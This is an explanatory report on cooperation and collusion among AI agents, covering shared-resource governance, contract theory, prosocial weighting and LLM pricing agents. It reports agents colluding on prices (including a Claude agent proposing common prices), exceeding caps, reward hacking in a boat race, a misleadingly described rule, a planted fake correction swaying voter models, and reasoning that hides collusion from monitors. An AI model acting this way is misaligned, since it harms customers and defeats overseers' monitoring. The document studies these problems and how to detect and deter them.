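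The agents learned to cooperate when the planner was present, but did not learn mutual cooperation in any of the games without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become rare, because it then seldom had to intervene. Cooperation continued in only some of the games after the researchers switched the planner off. Self-interested agents then have a reason to keep cooperating only where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

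Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained a planner for a larger problem, in which simulated players in a network shared many small, overlapping pools. Cooperators paid into nearby pools, the contents grew, and a rule divided the proceeds. Players tended to copy neighbours who did well, and those who became too poor could no longer contribute.

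Equal shares reduced cooperation almost to zero because defectors received as much as contributors. Shares proportional to contributions kept about half the players cooperating but produced great inequality, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65 (0 is perfect equality). The trained planner raised cooperation to close to 100 per cent, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3.

Oin and colleagues then replaced the planner with a simpler rule that performed almost as well. The rule protects players with few connections from poverty, rewards those with a moderate number according to what they contribute, and redistributes from the best connected. This helps with governance because companies can read and debate a short rule, but not the inner workings of a neural network. The players in both studies were far simpler than LLM agents, which might notice how a planner works and try to exploit it.

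### Who checks the rules

Agents that use a resource every minute are well placed to draft rules for it, and they can revise those rules faster than people can. Tests catch some of their mistakes, but a test on the current state of a resource can miss a rule's later effects. In one of Rehm's runs, the preview of a law showed all five agents staying in the game, and they passed it unanimously. Two rounds later, the law removed four of them. Another law was described as a fair lottery, but its code chose whom to remove by length of membership.

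When every voter runs on the same model, whatever misleads one voter may mislead them all, so the vote is not an independent check. In Rehm's experiment, all the voters ran on one model, which also wrote the summaries on the ballot. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve the needless removal of an agent. A fake official correction, which claimed that fish were scarce and that the agent had consented, raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40.

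Ghoroghi proposes that software separate from the agents should check every action before it takes effect and block any that breaks the rules. The software would enforce two tiers of rules, the upper one harder to amend. A rule belongs in the upper tier if the worst harm that current members could do by changing it is greater than the worst harm from being unable to change it quickly. The people harmed by a change are often absent. In Ghoroghi's examples, which involve buildings, the software would use a simulation to predict, say, whether a command would leave a flat too cold. The simulation can be wrong, so someone must audit the software, hear appeals against its decisions and make sure that a blocked command leaves the system in a safe state.

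On the cluster, the companies' staff should approve anything in the upper tier. That includes membership, deposits, penalties, the choice of auditor, the procedure for amendments and, if the companies use a trained planner, the goal it pursues. An agent that votes for a higher deposit commits its company's money, and a vote to expel a member is hard to undo.

The agents could safely adjust the cap within a range, such as 10 to 15 units. At either end of that range, each company earns 600 per round instead of 625, so a poor decision loses it at most 25. But the penalties must deter overuse at every cap in the range. With a cap of 10 units, the first extra unit is worth almost 50 to the agent that takes it. If one breach in four is detected, a fine of 150 per unit costs the agent only 37.5 on average, so a selfish agent would take 6.25 units too many. The staff would need to raise the fine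 to 200 per unit before letting the agents lower the cap to 10. The checking software should also recalculate the gain from defecting whenever a rule changes.

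## What rules cannot specify, and agents that value others' welfare

Most of the rules proposed for the cluster depend on how many units each agent uses, because the operator can measure that. Other behaviour is harder to measure. An agent can stay within its 12.5 units and still fill a shared disk with temporary files or run careless code that slows down other agents.

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what each party receives for every action in every possible circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts are almost always incomplete. People can't foresee every circumstance, and a clause for each one they do foresee would cost too much to write. An order for peas, for example, may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. Some facts are hidden from one party, and others are known to both but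 can't be proved in court. Parties also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later.

The same problem arises when developers specify an AI system's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, but an AI agent may not take them into account.

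### A theorem about incomplete rules

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that incomplete rules reduce the total payoff of selfish agents, and that agents that care about the group can remove this loss. Their model has a finite number of possible states of the world, each with a known probability. States that the designer of the rules can't tell apart form a *cell*, and a rule must treat them alike. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions gives the highest total payoff in all of its states.

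The busy and quiet days described earlier form such a cell. When total use is X, a unit is worth 140 − X on busy days and 60 − X on quiet ones, and only the agents know which kind of day it is. Total use should be 70 units on a busy day and 30 on a quiet one, so no single plan is best for both. With a flat fee of 37.5 per unit, the average total payoff is 2,756, compared with a maximum of 2,900. The difference of 144 is the *cooperation gap*, the expected shortfall from the maximum when agents play the best Nash equilibrium available under the rule.

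The theorem is that if a condition called strict incontractibility holds, the gap is positive under every rule the designer could use. A corollary is that, under the same condition, the gap has a single positive lower bound for all of these rules.

### How much the theorem assumes

An incontractible cell does not always cause a loss. The operator could charge each agent a price per unit equal to the number of units that the other three use, which is the harm that an extra unit does them on any kind of day. If they use 52.5 units on a busy day, an agent that uses x units earns

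x(140 − 52.5 − x) − 52.5x = x(35 − x),

which is highest at 17.5, a quarter of 70. The same fee leads to 7.5 units each on a quiet day. Both optimal outcomes are now equilibria, so the gap is zero, although the operator still can't tell the days apart.

The theorem rules out such cases by assuming strict incontractibility, which means that under every allowed rule, there is some state in which no optimal outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The best equilibrium in that state is therefore worse than the optimum, which is essentially the whole proof. The important question is when strict incontractibility holds, and Huang and colleagues give two sufficient conditions in an appendix.

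The first condition is that a selfish deviation leaves the same evidence as cooperation. Any fine or reward then applies equally to both, so the agent still gains by deviating. The second is that the available fines and rewards are too small. On a busy day, an agent with an equal share of the optimal 70 units gains 689 by deviating, and unequal shares make the largest gain larger. If the operator could fine an agent at most 500 and had no other sanction, the optimum would not be an equilibrium on busy days. Neither condition depends on whether the designer can tell states apart, so either could cause the loss even if there were only one state.

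The corollary needs a further argument, because a positive loss under each rule does not imply a positive minimum loss across all rules. Suppose the operator of the original cluster could charge any fee below 37.5 but not 37.5 itself. A fee of 37 would reduce the total payoff by 0.16 from its maximum of 2,500, a fee of 37.4 would reduce it by less than 0.01, and there would be no smallest loss. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming a finite number of states and actions, and by counting only equilibria in which agents don't randomise. The total payoff then has a smallest possible shortfall, and the minimum loss is that shortfall multiplied by the probability of the least likely state. This minimum can be tiny. If agents on the cluster could use only whole units, the smallest shortfall would be 1 out of 2,500.

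*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, a paper from May 2026, says that "no realistic mechanism" can eliminate the loss. Its ICML conference abstract changes "realistic" to "common", which is easier to defend. Some economists doubt that incompleteness matters so much. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that parties who can't describe future events can still write an equally good contract in terms of payoffs, if they can forecast those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Others have disputed whether those conditions are realistic.

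### Giving weight to the total payoff

A prosocial agent gives weight to others' payoffs as well as its own. Huang and colleagues model this by having agent i maximise

u_i + λW,

where u_i is its own payoff, W is the total payoff of all the agents, and λ is zero for a selfish agent. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, work out how large λ must be for a social optimum to become a Nash equilibrium. If a deviation gains the agent g and lowers the total by L, it stops paying once λ is at least g/L.

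In one prisoner's dilemma from Huang and colleagues, two retail companies each decide whether to consult their staff about an AI programme or impose it.

| | B consults | B imposes |
|---|---|---|
| **A consults** | 5, 5 | −5, 9 |
| **A imposes** | 9, −5 | 0, 0 |

If both agents consult, A could gain 4 by imposing instead, but the total would fall from 10 to 4. A therefore has no incentive to deviate when λ is at least 2/3. At that value, A weights B's payoff 40 per cent as much as its own. Mutual imposition is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches to consulting alone loses 5 and raises the total by only 4. It would switch only if λ were at least 5/4.

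On the cluster, four agents with the same λ each use 100(1 + λ)/(5 + 8λ) units in equilibrium.

| λ | Units each | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 556 |
| 1 | 15.4 | 592 |
| 2 | 14.3 | 612 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 624 |

No finite λ brings use down to exactly 12.5. Near the optimum, an agent that uses d extra units gains d(37.5 − d) and lowers the total by only d², so a small enough deviation is always worth making. Apt and Schäfer show that the required λ is also infinite in their version of the tragedy of the commons. But the deviations that remain at high λ do little harm, and a λ of 1 recovers 85 per cent of the loss.

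Prosocial agents can make up for incomplete rules because they act on what they know without anyone having to verify it. This works only if the agents know something that the designer doesn't, such as whether a day is busy. Huang and colleagues also prove that a shared positive λ never destroys an optimal equilibrium that selfish agents already have, but they cite a 2010 finding that altruism can do harm in some congestion games.

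### Contracts with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested these ideas with five models in prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts, presented as stories with stated payoffs. Two copies of a model could negotiate a contract before choosing their actions. In one version, each agent also chose between high and low effort, but the contract could not mention effort. Some contracts were unenforced promises. For others, a coding model turned the agreement into a program that could fine agents, transfer points or override their actions.

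The table shows how often the pair reached the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort.

| | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish prompt | 0% | 10.4% | 38.9% |
| Neither prompt | 9.2% | 88.7% | 87.3% |
| Prosocial prompt | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues call this measure efficiency, but it counts any outcome below the optimum as a complete failure. Selfish agents with enforced contracts cooperated in about 82 per cent of cases, though often with little effort, and earned 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without contracts. In the version without hidden effort, they trailed prosocial agents by only 16 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

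The payoffs also suggest that hidden effort explains only part of the selfish agents' shortfall. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 12 to each agent before the cost of effort, and mutual defection is worth 0. If a contract forces both agents to cooperate, the study's formulas leave them with this game:

| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **A slacks** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

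This is a game of Chicken. Each agent prefers to slack if the other works hard, but to work hard if the other slacks. The best equilibria have a total payoff of 19, only 5 per cent below the maximum of 20. Selfish agents can do much worse if both slack, or if they write a contract that fails to prevent defection. Both working hard is an equilibrium only if λ is at least 2, because an agent that slacks gains 2 and lowers the total by only 1.

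The results for agents with neither prompt are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. These agents reached the optimum in 88.7 per cent of games after making promises that nobody enforced, so they did not need to be told to care about the total. One published prompt instructed agents to honour their commitment, which may explain part of this result.

### Cautious caps in the fishery

The second experiment added contracts to the GovSim fishery and varied how many of the five agents were prosocial, from none to all. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and made the lake last about four months longer. For comparison, a group could sustainably catch at most 600 tons over the year when the fish stock doubled every month.

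With this steady regrowth, unenforced contracts raised the catch by about 32 tons, but enforced ones lowered it by about 28. Groups often set caps far below the sustainable 10 tons per agent. One GPT-4o group allowed each agent 1.5 tons a month until the stock recovered to 75 tons. When an enforced contract was provably inefficient, the agents renegotiated it in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. They knew how fast the fish would regrow and could have written an optimal contract, so the smaller catch under enforcement came from poor drafting, which the theorem doesn't cover.

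Selfish agents tried to exceed the cap in 38.7 per cent of rounds under unenforced contracts and 28.2 per cent under enforced ones, where the software cut their catch back to the cap. Belief in enforcement can affect compliance even when the contract is the same. In a small test with Grok 4.1 Fast and a fixed cap of 3 tons, agents broke the cap 85 per cent of the time when told that nobody would enforce it and 51 per cent when told that it would be enforced.

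### Estimating how prosocial a model is

Huang and colleagues also estimated λ from how the models played the simpler games without contracts or instructions about whose payoff to maximise. They used the quantal response model described earlier, which allows for mistakes. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For all four, the data were consistent with pure self-interest. GPT-4o's estimate was 4.1, but its play was too noisy to establish a clear upper limit on λ.

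A low λ doesn't fully describe how these models behave. An agent that cares only about its own payoff would break an unenforced promise whenever doing so raised that payoff, yet the same models mostly kept such promises in the games with hidden effort. In the collective-risk game, several other models gave up their own payoff even when nobody benefited. An operator who estimated λ in one game could therefore mispredict behavior in the next.

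### Objections to relying on prosocial agents

The prosocial prompt in the fishery experiment made the group's total catch each agent's goal. In the prompt's example, an agent that caught 10 tons while the others caught 40 would get a reward of 50, compared with 10 under the selfish prompt. The experiment mainly shows that models pursue the goal they are given, and that a group does well when all its members pursue the group's total. It didn't test agents that give some extra weight to their own payoff, as those in the cluster table do.

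Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. If three agents on the cluster care only about the total and the fourth is selfish, there is an equilibrium in which the selfish agent uses all 50 units and earns 2,500. The other three use nothing, because any unit they used would lower the total. If the three prosocial agents instead had a λ of 1, they would earn 331 each, less than if everyone were selfish, and the selfish agent would earn 1,322. Each company on the cluster does better with a selfish agent than with one whose λ is 1, whichever of these two types the other companies deploy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse.

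A company may also consider a prosocial agent disloyal. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, 2026) point out that people who give an agent access to their bank account don't want it to donate their money freely to good causes. They argue that an agent should put its user's interests first and cooperate only when both sides benefit. In their experiment, pairs of agents traded coloured chips to cross a board, and contracts that the agents negotiated themselves could improve on ordinary trading.

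Companies might accept prosocial agents if they could check that other companies' agents were prosocial too. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code. But neither a published prompt nor a good test result guarantees how an agent will behave in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes studying which properties of agents lead to good outcomes and how to measure those properties.

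### Mechanisms that need no goodwill

Tewolde argues that the designer of an open system can't assume that every agent has the same moral instructions, or that an instruction to sacrifice payoff will survive pressure to perform better. Contracts and mediators avoid this problem because they can make it in selfish agents' interest to cooperate, as they did in CoopEval.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a mediator that could carry out trades for agents that delegated to it. Eighteen agents, each told to maximise only its own payoff, had to trade goods over 200 rounds. The mediator worked best of the eight arrangements tested. Ng and Shen then added hostile agents and repeatedly improved their prompts. The most successful attack lowered honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 per cent, but the market did not collapse. The mediator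 could observe exactly which goods each agent delivered, which made trades easier to enforce than a contract on effort would be.

### Training for cooperation

Developers could also train agents to cooperate, which may be more durable than a prompt. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion. The examples came from a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five, whose members discussed each move and then voted. One trained agent with four untrained teammates raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. When the trained agent could state its vote but not argue for it, the rate was 38 per cent, so most of the effect came from persuasion.

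The training also carried over to a survival simulation in which every agent was prompted to exploit the others. Trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 per cent of their interactions, compared with 21.6 per cent for untrained ones. This is some evidence that a trained disposition can withstand instructions to act selfishly, although each population contained only agents of one kind.

Hsing and colleagues chose training examples in which the agent cooperated whatever its opponents did, and removed those that justified retaliation. An agent trained this way may be easy for a selfish rival to exploit. The cluster would still need caps and penalties to limit how much a selfish agent could take, but the training could influence behavior the operator can't measure, such as whether the agent clears its temporary files from the shared disk.

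## Cooperation that harms outsiders

The formula for the cluster also describes four firms that sell the same product, where x_i is a firm's sales and 100 − X is the market price. If each firm limits its sales to 12.5 units, the firms are acting as a cartel, and each earns 625 instead of 400. The methods that sustained restraint on the cluster, such as threats to resume competing or a contract with payments for extra units, would also sustain the cartel.

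### Who gains and who pays

Restraint raises the price from 20 to 50. Customers pay 30 more for each of the 50 units they still buy, which costs them 1,500. They lose another 450 because they stop buying 30 units that were worth more to them than the old price. Altogether customers lose 1,950, while the four firms gain only 900.

To tell whether an agreement harms outsiders, we can compare it with what the agents would do independently and see who gains and who loses. The companies that limit their use of the cluster also benefit from the agreement, while the sellers in the market gain at their customers' expense.

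Some cases are harder to judge. When four fishing firms cut their catch, they also raise the price of fish, but if the stock recovers, later customers may be able to buy more. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call the difficulty of separating useful cooperation from harmful collusion the "boundary problem", and expect where the line falls to depend on the setting.

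### Agents that keep prices high

Researchers found this behaviour in simple algorithms before finding it in LLMs. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish and colleagues later had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) recounts that prices rose above the competitive level although no prompt mentioned collusion. They rose further when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it pointed out that lower prices bring more sales. In 2024, Lin and colleagues had two firms run by LLMs choose how much of each of two products to make. Each firm came to specialise in the product it could make more cheaply, leaving most of the other market to its rival.

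Newer models also coordinate on prices. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents with the same wholesale cost set prices, each to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. The paper gives no price levels. The agreed minimums are stronger evidence of harm than the matching prices, which do not prove harm on their own because sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under fierce competition.

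*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar case from Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". According to Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent's instructions were to maximise profits at all costs, so it had more encouragement than Anthropic's.

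But high prices are not inevitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a repeated pricing game. Most sellers were copies of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and "patient" agents were told to value future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one that values only current profit | 10% |
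| Two patient agents, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers weakened coordination, except when a larger model faced a smaller one. In that case, the larger model set a price and the smaller one learned to follow, which kept prices 21 per cent above the competitive level. Adding a third seller didn't help customers, but adding a fourth and fifth did. Anthropic's agents coordinated in groups of up to eight, so having more sellers may protect customers less when the agents are newer models or can talk to each other.

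### Proving that a cartel exists

High prices harm customers whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If sellers keep prices up by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them, a regulator has to remove the threat. If they have misjudged the market, a better-informed rival can undercut them and take their customers. Competition law also targets agreements between people, and may not cover programs that keep prices high without one.

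Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to distinguish the two causes. They copy a market partway through a run and force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. They compare the rival's next prices in the copy with those in the original. The market has an enforced cartel if the rival responds more strongly than a seller maximising its current profit would, and the price cut reduces the overall profit of the seller that made it.

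They applied the test to small Qwen models that had learned to set prices by trial and error. Some had trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against one that often undercut them. Paired with their own copies, both kinds of agent charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10 per cent price cut, so the cut was profitable. Those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, so it lost money. A regulator looking only at prices and profits could not have told the two kinds apart. Even the agents trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices in only four of nine training runs.

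Of nine pricing agents given only a prompt, GPT-5.2 was the only one that punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also cast doubt on some earlier evidence from Fish and colleagues, who had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price and interpreted this as a sign of reward and punishment. The same pattern appeared in a model whose only objective was current profit, and which therefore had no incentive to punish.

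The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle whether they are colluding. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, but other models also wrote about price wars and never started one. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compares what nine models wrote about their prices with statistical patterns in those prices. The most collusive model openly stated an aim to cooperate but misdescribed what its prices depended on. GPT-5 kept prices above the competitive level, and when three firms competed, its reasoning was more accurate than any other model's. A monitor that looks for dishonest explanations would therefore miss GPT-5's high prices.

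### A public rulebook with penalties

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether outside enforcement could stop firms run by LLMs from dividing a market. A companion paper by Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), also called *Institutional AI*, argues that agents that each pass a safety test alone can still drift into collusion, so developers should also design the incentives those agents face.

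The experiment repeats Lin and colleagues' game, a *Cournot market*, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two firms each make two products, and each can make one of them for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms simply maximised profit. In the second, each prompt included a written ban on coordinating output, dividing the market or restricting production, with a warning that someone might be monitoring. The third used a *governance graph*, which is a map of the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. It works as follows:

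1. Before the first round, the software publishes a rulebook with the graph, the penalties and the ways to recover. A firm starts as "active" and can move to "warning", then "fined", then "suspended".
2. Each round, a monitoring program called the Oracle checks public market data for four signs: firms changing output in step, firms' outputs staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. If a sign crosses a fixed threshold, the Oracle opens a case.
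3. The rulebook determines which move the case calls for. A second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the move, carries it out and records it in a permanent log.
4. Each firm's next prompt states its own standing, its rival's standing and what it must do to recover.
5. A firm regains good standing when its penalty expires or its conduct improves. Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

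Fines start at 35 per cent of a round's profit and rise to 75 and then 100 per cent, with a minimum of 200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Otherwise, the software never changes a firm's output.

The penalties deter collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance that collusion is penalised, S is the expected size of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the four-seller market, each cartel member earns 625 per round, which is 225 more than it would earn without the cartel. A fine of 35 per cent comes to only 219, so it would fail even if the Oracle caught every violation, and repeat violations need the higher fines on the scale. A fine of 75 per cent works if the Oracle catches at least 48 per cent of violations, and a fine of 100 per cent works if it catches at least 36 per cent.

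Each regime had 90 runs, divided among three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much the firms specialised and dominated a product compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
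| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The governance graph lowered the average grade for all six pairs. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the grade for pairs of Grok 4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement led to 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 governed runs had at least one penalty or warning, so the threat of penalties alone did not make the firms comply from the start.

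### What the grades leave out

The researchers graded the runs on the same two measures that the Oracle monitored, specialisation and market concentration. The Oracle's notices also included the instruction to "diversify across commodities". This is good evidence that agents change a behaviour when it is named in a rule, checked every round and fined. It is weaker evidence that they stopped colluding, because firms could still restrict output in ways the Oracle didn't monitor. The firms under the written ban also received no regular feedback, so part of the difference may come from the notices rather than the fines. A fourth regime with notices but no penalties would separate the two effects.

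It is also unclear whether customers gained. Under the study's equations, competing firms would charge about 63 for each product. If each firm made only its cheaper product and chose the most profitable amount, the price would rise to 70 and customers would lose. But Lin and colleagues' agents often produced more than the most profitable amount, with one firm making roughly 80 units of a product and the other 5. That split would count as severe collusion, even though the price would be 57.5, which is below the competitive level.

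The profit figures raise the same doubt. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round, so the ungoverned firms earned more than competitors would only if a run lasted 27 rounds or fewer, and Lin and colleagues' games lasted 50. Price data would have settled the question, and future tests of this kind should report it.

The study has other limits. Every market had two firms, which could not send each other messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues knew in advance what market division looks like in this game, and their enforcer was a program that saw every quantity and always followed the rulebook. They set its thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that it would miss some collusion in the early rounds. They were also testing their own framework and chose its penalties after trial runs in the same market, although they fixed the rules before collecting the final results.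 They acknowledge the narrow setting and warn that firms may learn to stay just under fixed thresholds.

### Warnings, damages and new sellers

Other experiments with written bans have had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, prices went from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. The same model did worse under the written ban in *Institutional AI*. One possible reason is that an agent setting prices can obey by charging less, whereas a firm with one cheap product and one expensive product has a good reason to specialise even if it isn't colluding. A firm that profits from high prices also has little reason to add such an instruction, and a regulator may be unable to check whether it did.

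Garra compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, two agents averaged 0.57 without regulation. A warning in the prompt lowered this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from their profits lowered it to 0.08, although the agents never learned the formula. The deductions grew with the accumulated overcharge, because a fine that is the same at every price gives a cartel no reason to lower its price. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level had the largest effect, lowering the index to −0.37 relative to the competitive price for the three-seller market. Each condition had only seven runs.

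A regulator has to know the competitive price to calculate damages, but Idowu and colleagues point out that perhaps nobody knows what competitive behaviour looks like in a new kind of market.

### Leniency and audits

Regulators also break up human cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. In 2016, the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros, while MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that report later.

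Immunity encourages a firm to confess only if staying silent is risky. In the four-seller market, a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 gives up 2,025 in future profits by ending the cartel. Even with immunity, it gains from confessing only if it would otherwise expect a fine larger than that, perhaps because another member seems likely to confess first. A reward for reporting would make up the difference, but agents might then take turns colluding and reporting to collect it, or accuse innocent rivals. And an agent that arrived at high prices by trial and error may not recognize its pricing as collusion, and so have nothing to report.

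Audits don't depend on a confession. Idowu and colleagues recommend recording agents' messages, actions and use of memory, and inspecting a random sample so that agents can't predict when they will be checked. An auditor could also use Tran and Yu's forced price cuts if it can run copies of the agents in a realistic replica of their market. Even then, a test that cuts prices for one round would miss sellers that punish only larger or longer cuts.

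### When openness helps the wrong group

A market regulator may have to do the opposite of what a cluster operator does. Agents on a cluster cooperate more easily when they are few, reason alike and can see one another's use. The same conditions help sellers keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues' results support having more sellers, more varied algorithms and less access to rivals' data. In a container shipping case, the European Commission made companies stop announcing planned price rises because the announcements let them signal to one another.

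Colluding sellers need stable identities to punish the right rival, and a regulator needs them to sanction the right company. A marketplace can verify who owns each agent and tell the regulator but not the other sellers.
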